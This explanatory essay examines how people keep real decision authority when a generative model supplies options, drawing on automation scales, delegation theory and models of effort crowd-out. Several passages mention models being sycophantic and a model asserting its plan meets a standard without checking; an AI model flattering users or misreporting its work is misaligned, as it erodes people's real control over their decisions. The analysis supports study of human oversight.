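# Keeping the decision in human hands when a generative model explores the options

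## What does it mean to let a model explore and a human decide?

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or code in reply to a written request. Many people and organisations now use them to search for ideas, plans or answers, but leave the final choice to a person. For example, a manager at a parcel company asks a model for ten ways to cut delivery times and gets ten, each with a sentence or two in its favour. The manager picks the fourth, which is to open a small depot on the far side of the city. The manager formally made the decision, but how much of it was the manager's depends on which parts of the work count as deciding.

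A decision like this has five stages: setting a goal, generating options, evaluating them, choosing one and acting on it. The manager set the goal (faster deliveries, rather than cheaper or more punctual ones), made the choice and will handle the depot. The model did the exploration, which means it searched for possible options. This determined the option set, the ten measures the manager saw out of everything the company could have done. Evaluation is harder to assign, because the manager read the model's argument for each option before forming a view on any.

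In practice, people use a model at almost any stage of their work. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) followed students through academic tasks and found that they used a chatbot at seven points, from explanation and brainstorming to evaluation and reflection, so the same program both generated ideas and evaluated them. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, sorted the teams' requests to an assistant by type. Of the 413 requests made in one stage of one experimental condition, about 40% asked the assistant to develop an existing idea, 30% asked for new ideas, and only 8.5% asked it to compare, judge or choose. Those teams seem to have done most of the evaluating themselves, although a count of requests misses the evaluation an assistant gives without being asked, through the order of a list and the adjectives it attaches to each item.

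### Where older schemes place the machine

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before generative models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described a scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, from complete human control to complete computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave a widely used ten-level version. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At higher levels, the person first has a limited time to veto, then can only be told afterward what the computer did, and at level 10 the computer acts alone.

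The manager with ten suggestions is at level 3, where the machine offers a few options and a person picks. The numbering varies. In the revised scale on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the human asks for options and selects from them at level 2. The arrangement is common. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) placed 20 of the 36 papers it reviewed, all on software that shares the work of data analysis with its user, at this level.

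Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. This improves on a single scale, since a machine may do nearly all of the analysis and none of the acting. But the four functions fit the parcel company badly. None of them covers setting the goal, and a single function covers both generating options and choosing between them, which the company splits between the model and the manager.

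The problem with Level 3 is that it describes a machine selecting a few options from a complete set of alternatives. On a control panel with six possible actions, an operator can see which ones the computer has ruled out. But nobody has a complete list of ways to speed up parcel deliveries, and the model does not start from one, so the manager who sees ten options cannot tell what is missing.

The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator" who is in charge at all times and does much of the planning, while the agent helps on demand. In the paper's example, the agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, so even at this level it affects what the user will find.

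### Prediction and judgement

The economics paper *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgement. The chooser picks an action x from a set X, and the payoff, u(x, θ), depends on the action and on θ, a state of the world about which the chooser is uncertain. Prediction is information about θ. Judgement, in the paper's deliberately narrow sense, is the effort of working out u, or what each action would be worth in each state. In the paper's example, a bank has to decide whether to accept a card payment. The decision is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a fraudulent payment through. A machine can estimate the probability of fraud, but someone at the bank has to decide how much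 weight to give each mistake.

Their baseline model has one safe action and one risky one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying with the present carrier is worth 4 to the manager, while a new carrier would be worth either 10 or 0. The winter is equally likely to be busy or quiet. The manager has not worked out what the new carrier would be worth in either kind of winter, and puts the chance of the good payoff at 30% in each. Switching then has an expected value of 3, so the manager stays. A perfect forecast of the winter changes nothing, because switching is still worth 3 in either kind. Now suppose the manager works out that the new carrier would be worth 10 in a busy winter and 0 in a quiet one. Without a forecast, switching has an expected value of 5. With a forecast, the manager can switch only in busy winters and expect 7, so the forecast now adds 2. Agrawal and colleagues find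 more generally that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult. On this account, machines make prediction cheaper, which makes people's judgements of how much each outcome matters more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that people supply the weights in their model. They state the assumption that only humans can do judgement, because an AI had no way to work out a utility function held by humans. They also take the set X as given. Both assumptions were reasonable for systems that classify scans and flag payments, but generative models make both harder to defend.

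The set X is the clearer case, because the manager asked the model to supply it. Models also rank what they propose. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest over 30 live crowdfunding projects, all launched after the models' training data ended. The best language models ranked the projects by likely fundraising success significantly more accurately than 346 managers and three investors did. This result doesn't undermine the economists' division, because the researchers had decided in advance that success meant money raised, and nobody asked the models whether that was the right thing to care about.

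Reasons and goals are harder to divide between human and model. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) sets out a seven-stage procedure in which the human contributes domain knowledge, ethical oversight and the standards of evaluation. The model detects ambiguities in the manager's request and writes clarifying questions, and evaluators then grade how well it justifies its answers. A question such as "do you mean average delivery time or the slowest tenth?" helps set the goal, because the manager who answers it might never have framed the problem that way. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks with generative AI, describes a form of collaboration in which the human keeps control of goals, constraints, evaluation criteria and final endorsement, while the model provides breadth, structure or challenge. The model's clarifying questions and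 ready-made justifications are likely to blur that division in practice.

Even the weights people give to competing goals may be predictable. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests systems such as Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that turns a described situation directly into a structured decision instead of writing free text. These systems came close to strong language models at predicting how individuals would answer surveys, at much lower cost, but they showed systematic bias and were weak at profiling individuals. If a system could reliably forecast how a particular manager would trade speed against expense, payoffs would start to look predictable too. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) accordingly describes a move from cheap prediction to cheap evaluation.

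In reply, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) defend the split in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, maintaining that writing and drawing are prediction too and that human judgement remains essential. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they distinguish two kinds of judgement. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgement is recognising where a process could start or improve, as the manager did in noticing that deliveries were slow. In their model, opportunity judgement always complements cognitive tools, while payoff judgement does not always do so. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model's "judgment" is only a probability distribution over the next piece of text, with no preferences behind it and nothing at stake.

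Even if a model has no values of its own, its ranking can replace the manager's own weighing of the options if the manager simply adopts it. In its work on decision-support tools, CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes how people facing complex choices can go beyond delegating well-understood processes and trust the system with part of the judgement itself, treating it as a guide or even an "oracle".

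### The right to decide and influence over the decision

Imagine a head of department who signs every contract that the company lawyer drafts. She has the right to refuse any of them and never does, because she could not tell a good indemnity clause from a bad one. She holds formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. The lawyer holds real authority, the actual influence over what is decided. The terms come from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who trace the gap between the two to information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse, provided that their aims are not too far apart. So the signature need not be a sign of laziness. Overload has the same effect, as does lack of time: Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis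 jury who wait for the finished document and then have little option but to accept it. (Their formal model also covers how hard each side works to become informed.)

The manager's position depends on what they know about depots, drivers and traffic, and on whether they use it. A manager who strikes out three suggestions as unworkable, merges two others and asks for more has the same formal authority as one who takes the fourth suggestion because it sounds sensible. Many people seem to want to keep at least that authority. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) separates initiative (who starts a task), control (who oversees it) and the final decision. It cites earlier work by Lubars and Tan in which users were typically happy to hand over the initiative on unfamiliar tasks but preferred to keep control and decision rights.

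Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, is one way a person can lose real authority over a decision while keeping formal authority. The person may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. When the model gives a list of options, the second kind of error includes failing to think of an option that isn't on it.

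Two more terms describe how well the person and the model do together. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone, while synergy means that the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose that a person working alone gets 70 cases in 100 right, a model alone gets 85, and the person using the model gets 80. This is augmentation but not synergy. A firm could truthfully report the gain from augmentation even though it would have made fewer mistakes by using the model alone. This situation seems to be common. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Afroogh and colleagues summarise, found that people with AI generally beat people alone, but on average scored 0.23 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

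### Three things that "keeping agency" can mean

People who want to keep human agency in such arrangements may want any of three things. They may want the person to make good choices. They may want the person to cause the outcome, so that a different judgement on the manager's part would have led to a different depot, or to none. Or they may want the person to feel in charge. (Lawyers and ethicists have a more demanding notion, meaningful human control, which adds conditions about reasons and responsibility.)

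Making good choices, influencing the outcome and feeling in charge can easily occur without one another. A manager who always accepts an excellent model's proposals makes good choices but has very little influence on the outcome. A manager who overrules the model on a hunch causes the outcome, which may be bad. And a manager can feel fully in charge while always approving the first option on the list, especially if the model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with what its user already believes.

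Studies often measure only one of the three. The crowdfunding tournament and the meta-analysis measure the quality of choices, which could be high in either even if the person contributed nothing. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports a more useful experiment that measured both people's willingness to use an algorithm and their accuracy. Participants could take recommendations on students' performance from an algorithm or from an equally accurate human. When they had to hand over the decision completely, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. The chance to adjust its recommendation raised that preference by 7 percentage points but lowered accuracy, which a study of uptake alone would have recorded as a success. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly cautions that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure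 better outcomes.

Whether the person's judgment caused the outcome is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what would have happened had the person judged differently. An experimenter can test this by shuffling the list, or by putting a poor option at the top, and seeing whether the choice changes. Conversation logs give weaker evidence. In *From Consumption to Collaboration*, Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025) propose scoring each part of a conversation with a language model by whether the user is exploring or refining, and by whether the user engages constructively or just consumes answers. They illustrate the method with a made-up conversation about a market-analysis tool, in which the user begins with probing questions and later demands the best pricing strategy. Four of the seven prompts count as exploratory, and the conversation scores 71% for constructive engagement.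 They say the method still needs empirical validation. It also wouldn't show whether a manager at the parcel company had affected the outcome, because the manager could ask six searching questions about a list of ten options and still end up with the one the model would have chosen.

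## How much control does a right to accept or reject give?

Suppose the model examines the ten options and shows the manager at the parcel company only one, which the manager can accept or refuse. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how much this right to accept or refuse is worth. In their setting, an agent examines n candidates drawn independently from the same pool. Each candidate is worth x to the chooser and y to the agent. The agent shows the chooser one candidate, and the chooser can see its x but learns nothing about the others. If the chooser refuses, both sides get nothing. No money changes hands. Their examples involve human agents, such as companies that look for a way to structure a merger and bring one version to the regulator.

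If the chooser accepts anything, the agent shows its own favourite. The chooser can do better by announcing a minimum x in advance (an acceptance standard) and refusing any candidate below it. The agent's best reply is then to show its favourite among the candidates that pass. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some such standard always gives the chooser, on average, at least half of what they would get by examining all n candidates and taking the best. This holds however opposed the two sides' interests are. To set the standard, the chooser has to know n and how x varies across the pool, but doesn't need to know anything about y.

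### Why a standard secures half

The proof comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must either take the current one and stop or lose it for good. A prophet, who sees all the prizes in advance, takes the largest. A prophet inequality limits how far the gambler falls behind the prophet. Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a single well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

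An agent who faces an acceptance standard shows the chooser its favourite among the candidates that pass. If the candidates are lined up in the agent's order of preference, favourite first, this is the first one that passes, which is also the one this gambler would take. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so the chooser's holds for any preferences the agent has.

If the chooser sets the standard θ at the median value of the best candidate, at least one candidate passes half the time. The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus the sum of all the candidates' excesses over θ. Searching alone therefore yields at most θ + S on average, where S is the expected value of that sum. With the standard, the chooser gets at least θ whenever something passes, which contributes θ/2. The chooser also gets the excess of any candidate that is the only one to pass, because the agent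 then has nothing else to show. For each candidate, the chance that all the others fail is at least one half, so this adds at least S/2. The total is at least (θ + S)/2, which is half the upper bound for searching alone.

No acceptance standard can guarantee the chooser more than half of what they would average by searching alone. In an invented example, every batch contains ordinary candidates worth 1 each, and one batch in a hundred also contains a candidate worth 100. The agent prefers the ordinary candidates. The chooser would average 1.99 by searching alone. If the chooser accepts ordinary candidates, the agent always shows one, so the chooser gets 1. If the chooser accepts only the exceptional candidate, they get 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1.

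Richer communication would not help, since Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that any exchange between the two sides, however elaborate, leads to the same outcomes as some rule for accepting or refusing a single proposal. The guarantee does improve under more favourable assumptions, rising to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if x and y are unrelated. If the chooser can also see y, and demands more of proposals that the agent likes a lot, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as n grows.

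### Ten candidates, worked through

Let n be 10 and let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Searching alone then yields 10/11, or 0.91. Suppose first that y is unrelated to x. The agent's favourite is then a random pick for the chooser, so accepting everything yields 0.50. If the chooser sets a standard t, all ten candidates fail with probability t¹⁰. Otherwise the agent shows one whose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between t and 1, so the chooser expects (1 − t¹⁰)(1 + t)/2. This peaks at about 0.83, when t is around 0.72.

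Now suppose that the interests are exactly opposed, so that y = 1 − x. The agent's favourite is the chooser's worst candidate, and accepting everything yields 1/11, or 0.09. With a standard, the agent shows the worst candidate that still passes. The chooser then expects t − t¹⁰ + (1 − t¹¹)/11, which peaks at about 0.78 with t around 0.77. (The median standard from the proof is 0.93 here and would yield only 0.48 in both cases. It has to work for every possible pool, and this pool is a kind one.)

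| Chooser's average result | 10 candidates, y unrelated to x | 10 candidates, y = 1 − x | 100 candidates, y unrelated to x | 100 candidates, y = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching alone | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accepting everything | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Best standard | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

More exploration helps only a chooser who holds candidates to a standard. When the agent examines 100 candidates instead of 10, a chooser who accepts everything gains nothing if y is unrelated to x. If their interests are opposed, that chooser does worse, because the agent has more bad candidates to pick from.

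The example also shows that a high approval rate is weak evidence that someone has stopped deciding. With a standard of 0.72, the chooser refuses only when all ten candidates fail, and so approves 96% of what the agent brings. On record, this person would look much like the head of department who signs every contract. Yet the standard raises the average result from 0.50 to 0.83, because it changes what the agent brings. Still, it only sets a minimum. On average, 2.8 of the ten candidates pass, and the agent picks among them.

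### Turning down good proposals

A chooser with a standard of 0.72 has to refuse a candidate worth 0.6 and take nothing instead. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, whose setting Kleinberg and Kleinberg largely adopt, explain why this can be sensible. They began with merger policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm could propose merger A, which adds 10 to profits and costs consumers 2, or merger B, which adds 6 to profits and gives consumers 5. A regulator who cares about the total prefers B, at 11 against 8. If the regulator approves anything with a positive total, the firm proposes A. If the regulator approves only mergers that leave consumers no worse off, the firm has to propose B. But under this stricter rule, a firm that has only A available must drop it, and the regulator loses the total gain of 8.

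Armstrong and Vickers draw a similar lesson for companies. A chief executive who leaves the choice of investments to a junior manager should not, in general, approve every project whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital. But they also find that if the agent has to work to discover projects, the chooser may benefit overall from permitting some that harm the chooser, because this gives the agent a reason to look.

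### What the chooser must be able to do

The guarantee depends first on the chooser's ability to judge x. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, extend the theory to choices with several parts, such as hiring a team through a recruitment agency. They assume that the agency cannot gain by lying, because each proposal comes with evidence that is easy to check, like a candidate's CV. In *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024), the chooser can permit or forbid options in advance but cannot check how good the chosen one is. In one example, each of n options is worth almost 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and the agent's fixed preferences among the options outweigh any difference in value. With ten options, the chooser would get about 0.65 by searching alone but gets only about 0.10 by delegating, whichever options are permitted,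 because the agent always takes its favourite of those.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the chooser knows which options the agent is biased towards. As long as the options' values are independent, forbidding those it is most biased towards gives the chooser at least a third of what the best possible permitted set would give. A budget is one such rule, since a manager who cannot tell a good depot plan from a bad one can still refuse any plan above a certain price.

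*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a chooser who can check an option's value, but only at a cost, and an agent that can misreport the value of what it proposes. Inspecting only the agent's proposals can give poor results when inspection is expensive. The chooser can instead ignore the agent and search alone, but this can also give poor results when good options are rare. If consulting the agent is free, using the better of the two policies in each case gets the chooser at least a third of the best result attainable under these conditions.

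The chooser must also know roughly how many candidates the agent examined. In the worked example with y unrelated to x, a chooser who believes that the agent examined 100 candidates will set the standard near 0.95. If the agent examined only ten, the chooser refuses about 60% of the time and averages 0.39. Setting the standard too low loses much less. A standard of 0.72 applied to 100 candidates still averages 0.86, against a possible 0.97. A chooser who is unsure should therefore err towards the lower standard. For example, a manager given ten suggestions by a model may have only three ideas in different words, in which case n is closer to three.

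Finally, the chooser has to refuse proposals that fall below the standard, and the agent has to expect this. An agent who knows that the manager will accept 0.6 rather than get nothing has no reason to meet a standard of 0.72. If the chooser accepts half of all proposals whatever their value, and the agent knows which half, the average falls from 0.83 to 0.66 when y is unrelated to x, and from 0.78 to 0.44 when the interests are opposed. The guarantee no longer holds in the opposed case, because 0.44 is less than half of 0.91.

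Unpredictable checks can be even worse. Suppose the agent's interests are opposed to the chooser's and it cannot tell which proposals the chooser will check. It can show its favourite, with an even chance of gaining about 0.9, or show a candidate that would pass and gain at most 0.23. It will nearly always show its favourite. The chooser then refuses half of the proposals and gets very poor candidates from the rest, for an average below 0.05, less than accepting everything would bring. Spot checks deter this agent only if they are frequent or if failing one carries a penalty.

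### When the chooser cannot commit

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model a chooser who can refuse a proposal but cannot commit in advance to refusing it. An official who wants as much spending as possible puts a spending proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law sets. Voters approve the proposal if it is at least as good as that fallback.

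For example, a voter might want spending of 5 and an official might want 10, with spending set at 1 if the voter rejects the official's proposal. The voter will accept anything at least as close to 5 as 1 is, which means anything from 1 to 9. The official therefore proposes 9, and the voter accepts it, though it is no better for the voter than 1. If the voter could make a binding commitment to refuse anything above 6, the official would propose 6, which is still much better for the official than 1. But without that commitment, the official knows that the voter would accept 8 rather than get 1.

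The outcome depends heavily on the fallback. If it rises from 1 to 3, the official can get no more than 7, and if it is 5, no more than 5. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that the worse the status quo, the more the proposer gains from controlling the proposal. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, offers some evidence from a rule change in Oregon, where school districts had to seek voters' approval for their budgets. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. The better fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets.

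The parcel manager's fallback is whatever happens if they reject everything the model offers. A manager with a deadline tomorrow and no plan of their own is like the voter with a fallback of 1. A manager who already has a workable plan can turn down a mediocre suggestion, even without having promised anyone that they would.

### Asking for another batch

People who use a language model can usually refuse a proposal and request another within seconds, which gives them a better fallback than getting nothing. In the worked example with y unrelated to x, suppose the chooser may ask for one more batch of ten. Refusing in the first round is now worth 0.83, so the chooser can raise the standard for accepting the first proposal from 0.72 to about 0.88. The average result rises to 0.91, as much as the chooser would get by personally searching one batch.

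This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't plan ahead. An agent who knows that the second standard will be lower may hold back a candidate that passes the first. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) examines a related setting in which n options arrive one after another. It describes cases in which the agent waits for a later option it prefers, and the chooser gets only on the order of 1/n of what they would get by searching without the agent.

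Results from bargaining theory on repeated offers are mixed. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) consider a proposer who does not know the veto holder's ideal point. When both sides are patient, the veto holder's private knowledge can largely cancel the proposer's advantage, but under some conditions the proposer can also do as well as if it could commit to its future offers. What the proposer knows therefore matters to the chooser. Announcing a standard helps a chooser who will stick to it, but revealing the least they would accept encourages the proposer to offer only that.

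Repeated proposals can also move the fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever the legislature last adopted. Under a condition that holds in many settings with rich sets of policies, the setter gets her favourite outcome wherever the process starts, even though the voters anticipate what will follow. A single manager with settled preferences is better protected than a legislature, because they can refuse any change they consider worse. A committee that edits a model's draft by majority vote might not have that protection.

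### Several options and several agents

The parcel company may want two measures, in which case setting a minimum quality for each is not enough. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two safe options worth 1 each to the chooser and a risky one worth 12 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The chooser can take any two, and the agent prefers the safe ones. If the chooser sets no rule, the agent submits both safe options, for a total of 2. If the chooser announces that it will accept at most one safe option, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and the average total rises to 4. The chooser would average 4.75 by searching alone.

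With these rules, the guarantee of one half extends to a broad class of problems in which the chooser takes several items, provided that the agent gains something from every item accepted. More complicated limits on which items can go together, such as a shared budget for items of different sizes, lower the guarantee. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of just over 41% under such limits, up from a previous best of 11%, and shows that no rule can guarantee as much as 48.2%.

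Competition can partly replace the chooser's knowledge. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, an annotated reading list, that a chooser who knows nothing about how x varies cannot secure any fixed share of the best result from a single agent. With several agents, the chooser can take the best proposal. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) show in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* that if the agents know one another's options, the strongest has to offer at least as much as the second strongest could. This pressure disappears when one agent is far stronger than the rest. It can also disappear when agents don't know what the others have found, and in some such cases they all propose their worst options.

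A chooser who deals with the same agent many times can also learn the right standard from experience. In the simplest case in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023), where values stay fixed and the agent considers only the current round, the chooser's total loss over T rounds grows very slowly, no faster than log log T.

### Is a language model that kind of agent?

These results are all mathematical and concern agents with their own interests. None of the papers tests a language model. Hajiaghayi and colleagues come closest, listing people's use of generative AI to look for information among their examples of delegation. As the previous section noted, some researchers deny that a language model has any preferences.

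However, the theorem doesn't require preferences in that sense, only that something other than x determines which candidate the chooser sees. A model that tends to suggest the most conventional idea, or the one closest to what the user already believes, produces the same result as an agent who prefers such ideas. Here y describes the model's ranking, and the question is how closely that ranking matches the user's own.

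A useful model's ranking presumably lies somewhere between unrelated to x and identical to it. If it were identical, accepting everything would yield 0.91 in the worked example, and a standard of 0.72 would lower this to 0.88. If the ranking instead matched the chooser's half the time and was unrelated to it the other half, accepting everything would yield 0.70, and the same standard would raise this to 0.86. So a standard lowers the result slightly when the model is well aligned with its user and raises it a good deal when it isn't.

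The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the agent in the theory knows what each candidate is worth to the chooser and responds to the standard by finding one that passes. A model told that a plan must cut delivery times by a tenth may state that its plan will do so without having a reliable way to check. If the model does not effectively take the standard into account, and its ranking is unrelated to x, a single proposal passes a standard of 0.72 only 28% of the time. Rejecting the rest gives the chooser an average of 0.24, compared with 0.50 from accepting everything.

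The manager can keep the standard by asking for new proposals until one passes. In the example, this takes between three and four proposals on average and yields 0.86. But the manager is then doing the filtering that the theory assigns to the agent, and the result depends on the manager judging later proposals as carefully as the first.

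## Does holding the final say keep people working at the decision?

A manager who sends proposals back until one is good enough has to judge each one carefully, which takes effort. Holding the right to decide may give people a reason to make that effort. Aghion and Tirole made this argument about bosses and subordinates. In their model, a company can carry out one of several projects, and at first nobody knows what any of them is worth. The boss and the subordinate can each work to find out. If both succeed and the boss holds the right to decide, she picks her favourite and the subordinate's work makes no difference. He therefore has less reason to investigate the better informed he expects her to be.

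If a manager gives her subordinate the right to decide, she can no longer overrule him, so he works harder, but she has to accept that he will sometimes choose a project she likes less. Who holds this right affects the choice of project only when both of them are informed, because an uninformed party does best to go along with an informed one. But the subordinate sets his effort before he knows what the manager will find out, so if she keeps the right, the risk that she will overrule him discourages him whether or not she ends up informed.

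In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates try less when the boss pays more attention, so a boss can gain from being too busy to look into everything. This differs from models where a boss checks for fraud, in which more checking makes subordinates behave better. Aghion and Tirole expect companies to keep central control of activities that headquarters already knows well, since a subordinate's research adds little there.

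*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned this model into a laboratory game played for money. Players who held the right to decide worked harder than was profitable. Among those who lacked it, between 30% and 50% made no effort, although a little effort would nearly always have been profitable. Players who held the right gave it up only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected income. The right to decide therefore seems to motivate people even more than the theory predicts. However, both sides were human, and people may mind less when a program overrules them.

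### Putting an AI in the boss's place

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's research with an AI. With probability e, a human employee, such as the manager at the parcel company, learns what every project is worth. This probability measures the employee's effort, which lowers the employee's payoff by g(e). The AI learns the same thing with probability E, its reliability, without lowering anyone's payoff. The organisation's favourite project is worth B to the organisation and βb to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth b to the employee and αB to the organisation. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the two sides' interests agree. If neither the employee nor the AI learns anything, no project goes ahead and both sides get nothing.

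When the human decides, the employee chooses the effort at which

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e).

When the AI decides, the condition is

(1 − E)b = g′(e).

In both conditions, the left-hand side is the benefit of slightly more effort and the right-hand side is its cost. An employee who decides and has done the research gets b. Without the research, the employee would accept any recommendation the AI made and get Eβb on average, so the benefit of knowing is the difference. When the AI decides, the employee's research matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Since β is at most 1, an employee who holds the right to decide works at least as hard as one who doesn't.

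For example, suppose B = b = 1, α = β = 0.8 and g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e. Without an AI, effort is 1 and the organisation gets 0.80. With an AI whose reliability is 0.5, effort falls to 0.6 if the human decides. The organisation then gets 0.8 in the 60% of cases where the employee is informed and 1 in half of the rest, for an average of 0.68. If the AI decides, effort falls to 0.5 and the organisation gets 0.70.

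| AI reliability (E) | Effort if the human decides | Organisation's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Having the right to decide helps keep people working at every level of AI reliability, but they still put in less effort as the AI becomes more reliable. This is effort crowd-out, the drop in a person's own effort when a machine is likely to supply the answer. Because of it, the AI must reach a reliability of 0.75 when it decides, or 0.80 when the human decides, before the organisation does as well as it did without AI.

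Crowd-out also reduces the employee's influence. Suppose the employee always makes the final decision. When the AI's reliability is 0.5, the employee's own favourite goes ahead 60% of the time and the AI's recommendation 20% of the time. When the AI's reliability is 0.9, the shares are 28% and 65%. The employee has the same formal authority in both cases, but at the higher reliability most of the real authority has moved to the AI.

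The employee has no reason to regret this, because their payoff net of effort rises from 0.50 without an AI to 0.58 when they decide with the help of one that has a reliability of 0.5. The organisation bears the loss, so it can't count on employees to correct the problem.

In this example, the organisation always does slightly better when the AI decides, but this result depends on α and β. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the employee's favourite suits the organisation well, while the AI's recommendation suits the employee badly. With a reliability of 0.5, effort is then 0.75 and the payoff is 0.80 when the human decides, compared with 0.50 and 0.73 when the AI decides. Athey and colleagues find that the AI should always decide if E is at least as high as α, because even an employee who did all the research would then choose less well for the organisation.

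The harm that crowd-out does to the organisation also depends on the cost of effort, and is greatest where people would have worked hard on their own. In the main example, an unaided employee finds out everything, so the AI has little to add. If effort costs twice as much, an unaided employee makes an effort of 0.5 and the organisation's payoff is 0.40. An AI with a reliability of 0.5 raises the organisation's payoff to about 0.60, whoever decides, and any further improvement in the AI helps. Effort still falls, to 0.30 or 0.25, but the AI more than makes up for it.

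### Why an organisation might want a worse AI

Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by who decides and whether the organisation wants the AI to be as good as possible. A *replacement AI* is close to perfect and makes the decisions, so the organisation trains it as well as possible. An *augmentation AI* is weaker and advises a human who decides. It suits employees whose interests are close to the organisation's and whose effort hardly changes in response to the AI, so the organisation wants to improve this kind too.

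With an *unreliable AI*, the AI decides, but the organisation deliberately uses a version less reliable than it could be. The AI then fails often enough that employees have a reason to do their own research. In the main example, a company whose best available AI has a reliability of 0.6 would get a payoff of 0.73 by letting it decide, less than the 0.80 it gets without any AI. The payoff falls as reliability rises from 0 to about 0.38 and increases only after that, so the company should use either the best AI it can get or none.

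An *antagonistic AI* advises a human who makes the decision, and it recommends options that the human dislikes. Suppose that effort costs a quarter more than in the main example. The organisation then gets 0.64 without an AI, and the same if the employee decides with the help of an AI that has a reliability of 0.5. If this AI instead recommends a project worth 0.7 to the organisation and only 0.1 to the employee, the recommendation is worse for both. But the employee works much harder to avoid having to accept it, so effort rises from 0.48 to 0.76 and the organisation gets 0.69.

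Athey gave a more realistic example in an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school. Some hiring managers prefer applicants who resemble them. If a company gives them an unbiased AI but leaves them the final decision, they may read every application closely to argue for the person they already wanted. If the company lets the AI overrule them, it removes their bias from the decision but also reduces much of their motivation. An organisation should therefore not always want more effort, since people can put it into getting their own way.

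### What the model leaves out

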